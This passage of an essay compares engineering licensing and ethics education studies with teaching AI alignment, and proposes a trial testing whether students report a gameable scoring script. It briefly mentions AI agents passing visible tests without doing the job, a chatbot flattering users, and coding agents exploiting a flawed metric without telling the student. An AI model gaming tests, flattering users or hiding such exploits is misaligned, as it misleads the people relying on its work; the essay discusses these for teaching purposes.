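A second ACM group looked at safety-critical software in particular. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, who chaired it, report that it unanimously opposed licensing. Leveson had predicted certification nine years earlier, but had not said that the existing system for licensing engineers would work. The group's main objections were practical:

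- Candidates would first have to pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, including chemistry, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics.
- The exams were multiple choice, so every question needed one answer that was demonstrably correct.
- Experts had not agreed on what an engineer of safety-critical software should know.
- Nearly everyone who wrote such software would be exempt.
- Licensed engineers could face malpractice suits, so courts and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good engineering.

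Supporters of licensing replied that the public can't judge an expert's competence, and that many software failures came from ignoring simple, well-accepted design principles. If so, an exam on those principles could have done some good, even if, like a driving test, it couldn't guarantee safety. But the people writing dangerous software would have had to take the exam, and the exemption let most of them avoid it.

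Four years after the Texas decision, Kennedy and Vardi (2002) concluded in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had practically no effect. None of their students had asked about licensing, and the clearest change at their university was that it renamed its software engineering course "software construction". Kennedy and Vardi admitted that they had been sceptical from the start, but later events supported them.

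### An exam with 81 candidates

Supporters did get a national exam. NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA developed it with NCEES, the body that runs US engineering licensing exams. NCEES approved the project after ten licensing boards wrote in support. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante expected at least ten states to require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably every state within a few years.

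NCEES first offered the software engineering PE exam in 2013. According to NCEES, the first five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it discontinued this one after April 2019.

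Tim Miller of NCEES told NSPE that few people with software engineering degrees were taking the fundamentals exam, which they had to pass first. He added that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards don't regulate the profession. IEEE-USA InSight also blames the fundamentals exam, and notes that software engineers who can pass it may take the computer engineering exam instead. They can still get a licence this way, but most have little reason to want one.

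Britain's experience also suggests that demand was the main problem. According to a sidebar in Speed's article, British software engineers could become chartered engineers throughout the 1990s without a general exam in thermodynamics, but few applied because employers rarely asked for chartered status. US state laws create more demand for licences in civil engineering, where about 40% of engineers were licensed in 2001, compared with 10% in electrical engineering, according to Knight and Leveson.

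### Security without a licence

Programmers had a more immediate reason to learn about security, because attacks cost their employers money. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that copied themselves between computers, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company then stopped developing Windows for several weeks while its programmers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

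Customers and business partners added to the pressure. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires companies that write their own payment software to train the developers in secure coding. The requirement comes from contracts rather than law, but a shop that can't accept cards will quickly lose business.

Security also has faults that a lecturer can explain in an hour. One is SQL injection, which can happen when a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by their own command, and the database may run it and list every customer. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. Automatic tools can find many cases of this fault, and students can attack a practice website, repair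 it and attack it again.

Security, unlike wrong objectives, is now explicitly included in both ABET's criteria and CS2023. But a department could meet ABET's requirement with lectures on encryption, so the requirement doesn't show how many graduates have repaired an insecure program. Programmers still write code that allows SQL injection, decades after the remedy became standard.

Alignment could enter training the same way in areas where failures drive customers away, as they do with coding agents. Employers may then start asking about it in job interviews. Hardly any company profits from having its data stolen, but some profit from a bad objective, and the pressure on those companies will be weaker.

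### Bridges, programs and models

The table compares the three fields, mainly in the US. The last column refers to alignment, not to machine learning as a whole.

| | Civil engineering | Software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Design codes for loads and safety margins | Good for some faults, such as SQL injection | Useful checks and partial remedies, but no settled method |
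| Visible failures | Usually, once a structure falls | Sometimes; the Tyler fault took two accidents to find | Sometimes; a chatbot's flattery can look like success |
| Responsible signatory | A licensed engineer, for many plans | Rarely | No equivalent |
| Required teaching | Ethics in accredited degrees since 2001 | Ethics and security in accredited computing degrees | No common requirement to cover wrong objectives |
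| Legal force | Licensing laws and building codes | Rules for some products, such as medical devices | EU duties for high-risk systems, some of them postponed |

The analogy holds best for oversight. AECL relied on the same program to run the beam and to check that it was safe. A developer who judges a model only by its training reward makes a similar mistake. Both cases call for a check that is independent of the system being checked. Machine learning students could learn this from the Therac-25 without any new theory.

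The analogy fails mainly because alignment has no settled methods to certify. NCEES examiners could ask which of two policies earns the cleaning robot more points, since that question has one correct answer, but they could not fairly ask which reward guarantees a clean room, because any of the options might have a loophole they hadn't found. A pass would show that a candidate could recognise a bad objective, but not that they could build an aligned system.

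The exam would also go out of date. NCEES generally updates the specifications for its civil engineering exams every five to seven years, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*, whereas MIT's student group changed its alignment curriculum between the spring and summer of 2026.

It is also unclear who would sign off on an AI system. Knight and Leveson asked whether a licensing law for software should cover the people who write requirements, the designers, the programmers or the testers. For an AI system, the candidates would also include the people who compare its answers and the customer who writes its instructions. A bridge stays much as its engineer approved it, but a developer can retrain a chatbot a week after approval, so a signature on one version would not cover the next.

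Universities can teach a subject before anyone can certify it. They were already teaching bridge design in 1907, when the collapse of the Quebec Bridge exposed gaps in what engineers knew. Similarly, ACM opposed licensing software engineers because no test could guarantee safe programs, but it still wanted universities to teach people to write better ones.

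## What studies show that such teaching changes

Students at a Californian university who read a short article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes went on to buy less meat. This is some of the best evidence that a lesson in ethics can change what people do. Studies of scientists, engineers and programmers mostly use easier measures, such as test scores or what people say they would do, and the effects are often small. None of the studies below tested teaching about alignment, so they are only indirect evidence of what it might achieve.

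Such teaching could change four different things, and it can improve one without affecting the others.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The student can explain why a robot that earns points for dirt might dump it and collect it again |
| Reasoning | The student can work out how an unfamiliar reward might go wrong, and whom that would hurt |
| Intention | The student says they would report the problem even if it delayed the launch |
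| Conduct | The student reports it when there is a real launch to delay |

People can act against an intention within a day of forming it, as the foreman at the Quebec Bridge did when he decided to stop work and then carried on.

### Small gains on tests

Researchers usually report the result of a course as an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If taught students average 63.7 on a test, untaught students average 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is:

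(63.7 − 60) ÷ 10 = 0.37

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that the average taught student does better than about 64% of untaught students, compared with 50% if the course were useless. Ethics training that focuses on following norms typically has an effect of this size, and training based on general discussion has an effect of about 0.31. Other approaches have considerably larger effects.

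A pooled analysis of 26 evaluations found that ethics programmes for scientists had a modest benefit. The more successful programmes were interactive, used cases and had people practise making decisions. Results in business schools look worse. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that courses had minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

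The best way to teach seems to depend on the outcome being measured. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which combined 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, found that discussing and applying ethical standards helped people learn them, but courses that did well on other outcomes tended not to cover the standards. The most effective courses overall got learners emotionally involved in deciding how to handle a problem. A lecture that defines reward hacking and lists examples could therefore raise exam marks and do little else. ARENA's exercise, in which a student's own model fills its text with full stops, looks closer to what has worked.

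We can learn very little about conduct from these averages. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) notes that a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences, by Watts and others, did not try to assess behaviour. Almost all the studies available for that meta-analysis had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards. The evidence from medicine is also limited. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies. Only five described random assignment, and eight followed people up later.

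Training can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that a technique meant to improve individual researchers' awareness and compliance did not have the hoped-for effect and, if anything, tended to make people rationalise. The paper also cites evidence that training in research conduct can leave people overconfident about handling ethical problems. Alignment teaching could have a similar effect if engineers who have heard one lecture on reward hacking assume they would spot it and check less carefully.

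### Lessons inside technical courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is the best-known attempt to put ethics into ordinary computing courses. Ethics specialists and computer science lecturers together design a short lesson that students take as part of a technical course. Dougherty explains that it responded to a growing recognition that separate ethics courses did not reliably affect students' technical work. Between spring 2017 and autumn 2023, the programme placed lessons in every major area of undergraduate computer science except the theory of computing. Other universities have adapted the model.

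In pooled evaluations of programmes for scientists, by contrast, separate seminars did better than lessons inside existing courses. Both findings could be right, because a seminar may raise students' scores on an ethics test without affecting the code they write. Seminars may also do better because they contain more teaching, as an embedded lesson usually takes a single class session or less.

Research on how people apply knowledge in new settings gives some support to embedding. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer note that students often fail to apply even basic physics and mathematics to similar problems outside class. They are more likely to do so when the connection is easy to see and remember. A student who has just written a reward function can see at once how a lesson on bad rewards applies, but may not make the connection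 if the lesson came two years earlier in a philosophy department.

Dougherty suggests a lesson of this kind for the one area Harvard's programme had missed. Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computing, implies that no algorithm can correctly determine a non-trivial fact about what a program will do for every possible program. After proving the theorem, the lecturer asks which product claims would require such an algorithm. Dougherty's examples include verifying "aligned" behaviour in AI. Students would also need to learn the theorem's limits, because it doesn't rule out proving that one particular cleaning robot never dumps dirt.

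A good evaluation of such a lesson would look at students' later technical work. After a lesson on hiring models, for instance, the lecturer could set an ordinary assignment about predicting which patients need care, without mentioning ethics, and count how many students ask whether the data measure need or only past treatment. Asking students whether they found the lesson valuable is much easier, but the fact that Harvard's AI safety students liked their course didn't show what they would do differently.

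### Forty per cent would build the cheat

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics improved the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, many of them based on questions that real programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

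The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. The researchers still found no significant difference when they counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal. The company's cars had software that recognised when regulators were testing them and cut the pollution only then. This is very close to an AI agent that passes the visible tests without doing the job, except that people built the cheat deliberately. McNamara and colleagues' counts show how many participants were willing to build test-evading software:

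| Group | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Of the 105 professionals, 42 (40%) would have built it, though 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to an organisation's success. People can endorse ethics in general and still overlook it, or set it aside, in a particular task.

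News of Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards had been willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their choices resemble notorious cases. That would be a good reason to teach cases such as the GPT-4o update or the hospital model that misjudged asthma patients. But the study didn't assign students to learn about Dieselgate. Those who follow such news may already care more about the issues it raises, and they had also learned from the story how badly things went for Volkswagen.

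The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the code. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the experiment would probably not have detected an effect on one decision in ten. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code in front of them, while others found no effect. Reading a page of principles is also a much weaker treatment than taking a course. The experiment measured intentions, partly because the software engineering researchers interviewed in the pilot were reluctant to discuss dilemmas they had faced.

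### Caring less by graduation

A short ethics lesson also competes with everything else a degree teaches. According to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech surveyed more than 300 engineering students at four US institutions: a large state university, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college. She surveyed them once a year for four years and again 18 months after they graduated.

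In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech argues that engineering students' interest in public welfare may decline over their degree. Students also saw ethical and social issues, policy and writing as less central to their programmes than mathematics, science and technical knowledge.

Cech's explanation would apply just as well to machine learning. Engineering students learn their profession's code, which tells them to take public safety and welfare seriously. But Cech told EdTech Magazine, in *How Technology Creates Culture Disengagement* (2013), that the way their courses frame problems works against the code, because students come to see anything non-technical as irrelevant. A machine learning course in which every assignment supplies the objective and rewards the highest score frames problems in a similar way, and four years of such assignments could outweigh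 one lecture on reward hacking.

Another possible explanation, raised in *Disengaging or Disappearing*, is that engineering loses its most socially motivated students. Suppose ten students rate the importance of helping society, and five give it 4 points while five give it 2, for an average of 3. If three of the students who gave it 4 switch to another subject, the average among the rest falls to about 2.6, although nobody has changed their mind. Surveying the same students repeatedly helps to distinguish students leaving from students changing their minds, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. It doesn't rule out the effects of getting older or looking for a job, which might make students in other subjects less idealistic too.

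The four schools Cech compared differed in how strongly they emphasised social and ethical matters, but their students' beliefs about public welfare differed little, and more emphasis did not readily lead to more concern. Four schools provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a department could add alignment to its list of priorities and change its students' beliefs very little.

### Admitting to more misconduct

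*Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness* (Mazzola, Roy and Edwards, 2026) compared 65 people who had taken an optional engineering ethics course at Virginia Tech with 68 who had studied there without taking it. The course dealt largely with lead in the drinking water of Washington, DC, and Flint, Michigan, two scandals that its staff and students had helped expose.

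Of those who had taken the course, 35% admitted to knowingly behaving unethically, compared with 13% of the others. Those who had taken it also gave a higher median estimate of the share of people in their field who were unethical, 25% compared with 15%.

Taken literally, the first result means that the course made people worse, but it is at least as likely that the course taught them to recognise misconduct, including their own. Mazzola and colleagues accept that their data can't settle this. They also allow that hearing about so much wrongdoing might have made it seem normal.

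A survey about alignment would have the same problem. Engineers who have just learned about specification failure should be able to remember more bad objectives from their own past work, so a good course could make their record look worse. Confidence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Mazzola and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students who took a week-long ethics module felt less prepared than those who hadn't, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know.

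The two groups also differed before the course began. Students chose whether to take it, and nobody surveyed them beforehand. About 40% of the former students replied to the survey, compared with 21% of the others. Mazzola was one of the 65 who replied, and later became the course's teaching assistant and helped analyse the data. The researchers adjusted for gender, experience, degree and year of enrolment, but couldn't adjust for how much people already cared about ethics.

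The survey is more useful on teaching methods. Asked to pick the two most meaningful assignments, 60% of former students chose a mock press conference in which they played officials answering for the lead in Washington's water. It took three to five hours, compared with about 40 for the final project, which 51% chose.

Before the press conference, students learn what the agencies knew at the time. Lecturers playing politicians and angry residents then ask them the questions that the real officials faced. Students can tell the truth, shift the blame, or protect the other agencies in the hope that those agencies will protect them. Many are surprised to find that they knowingly deceived the public, much as the real officials did. Afterwards, they watch recordings of the actual event.

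A machine learning course could copy this with little effort. Students could play a team whose chatbot has just reached record satisfaction scores. The day before, one team member discovered that it flatters users who describe delusions, and someone has to tell the executive who wants to launch it. Role-play doesn't show how the students will behave in a job, but it lets them feel the pressure that the exam question leaves out.

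### What students bought for lunch

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer measured conduct directly. Their first study included 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. They assigned some discussion groups to the ethics of eating meat and the others to the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage of factory farms.

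The researchers then obtained records of what 495 of the students had bought at campus restaurants before and after the class. Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating it about as often. In earlier work, he and Joshua Rust had found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books.

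Schwitzgebel was wrong this time. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share with meat stayed at 52% in the charity groups but fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups after less than an hour of class.

The study had several flaws. Students did not join the groups entirely at random, and every teaching assistant who led a meat discussion was a vegetarian, so students may have been responding to the assistant more than the argument. The researchers also hadn't expected to get the purchase records, so they hadn't registered in advance how they would analyse them.

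The second study fixed some of these problems by using teaching assistants with various diets and showing the film to only half the groups. In a similar test by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante at Occidental College, also in California, economics students learned about the climate and health effects of meat, and the researchers followed their purchases for an academic year.

| Study | Students with purchase records | Purchases with meat, taught group | Purchases with meat, comparison group |
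|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, first study | 495 in total | 52% before, 45% after | 52% before and after |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, second study | 113 taught, 226 not | 51% before, 42% after | No change |
| Jalil and others | 215 in total | 58% before, 54% after, then back to about the old level by the end of the year | 65–67% throughout |

The first two rows cover purchases of at least $4.99, and the third covers all lunches and dinners. The second study compared students taking the courses with students who weren't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the three studies have different weaknesses and found effects in the same direction, so it is hard to maintain that ethics teaching never affects conduct.

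The fading at Occidental matters for professional training because a student may take a machine learning course at 20 and first choose an objective for a real product at 24. If the effect of a lesson lasts only a few months, a reminder at work might help more than a longer lesson at university.

Eating meat is also an unusually favourable subject for showing that teaching changes behaviour. The researchers chose it partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree that students should eat less meat, and because students face an obvious choice several times a day. Many students were probably undecided, and some may already have been thinking of cutting down. An engineer chooses an objective far less often, may not notice having done so, and may need a manager's permission to choose a different one.

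In one respect, alignment should be easier than giving up meat, which most people enjoy. Checking whether a robot has cleaned the room takes an engineer a few minutes and may save the product. The sacrifice comes later, if the check fails and somebody has to delay the launch.

### A trial for alignment teaching

Field randomly assigned experts to read short passages about AI risk, but measured their opinions rather than their work. Researchers could test how people act by hiding a flawed objective in a student project and counting how many students notice and report it.

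To test what such teaching changes, researchers would need a large machine learning course. A random half of the students would get an hour on wrong objectives, including an exercise in which their own model scores well without doing the intended task. The other half would get an hour on something equally useful, such as overfitting, rather than no extra lesson, because any extra hour of teaching might make students more careful.

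About six weeks later, every student would do the same project for an imaginary client. In the brief, the client would ask for a program that answers customers' complaints and solves their problems. The scoring script would give 1 point for each complaint closed within a day. Out of 100 complaints, a program that solves 60 and leaves the rest open would score 60, while one that closes them all without solving any would score 100. The data would also include which customers wrote back about the same problem, but the script would not use this information.

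The project should be quite different from the examples in the lesson. If students learned about a cleaning robot and then did a project on another one, the trial would mostly test their memory.

The researchers could measure all four outcomes:

- **Knowledge:** an exam question asks what a wrong objective is.
- **Reasoning:** students get an unfamiliar reward and predict how a system would exploit it.
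- **Intention:** a questionnaire asks what they would do if a client's measure were wrong.
- **Conduct:** the researchers count who tells the client about the scoring script before the deadline.

The questionnaire and exam should come after the project, so that they don't reveal what it is testing. The people who read the projects shouldn't know which lesson each student had. The project files would also distinguish students who missed the problem from those who looked at the repeat complaints but said nothing.

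Students might also learn to complain about every objective. To check for this, a study should also give each student a project with a sound scoring script and randomize the order of the two projects. If, for example, the lesson raises reports of the bad script from 20% to 35% while false alarms about the sound one stay at 5%, students have learned to tell the two apart. If false alarms also rise by 15 points, the lesson has mostly made students more suspicious of scoring scripts in general.

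The trial would need about 280 students in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%, and about 2,200 for a rise from 20% to 25%. These figures are for a trial that assigns each student separately at random. Assigning whole discussion groups would be easier to organise and would reduce talk between the two halves of the trial, but it would require more students, because people in one group share a teacher and influence one another. The Riverside courses had between 263 and 367 students each, so a trial at several universities could recruit enough students.

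Coding agents complicate the count, because an agent might notice the flaw and mention it, or exploit it without telling the student. Students should be allowed to use agents, since they will at work, but should hand in the logs. If the logs show that an agent warned a student about the script and the student submitted the 100-point program anyway, that is important evidence about the student's conduct.

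The same trial could test Green and Silbey's argument that incentives matter more than teaching. The researchers would offer a random half of each group a prize for the highest score. If the lesson makes students report the bad script only when no prize is at stake, Green and Silbey are largely right, and employers should consider bonuses before syllabuses. If the lesson works about equally well with or without a prize, the case for an hour in every core course becomes much stronger.

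Students would take part in an experiment without knowing its purpose, so an ethics board would have to approve it. Nobody's grade should depend on spotting the flaw, and the lecturer should explain it to everyone afterwards and give the comparison group the lesson it missed. The researchers should repeat the project a year later with a new client, because at Occidental most of the effect disappeared within a year.
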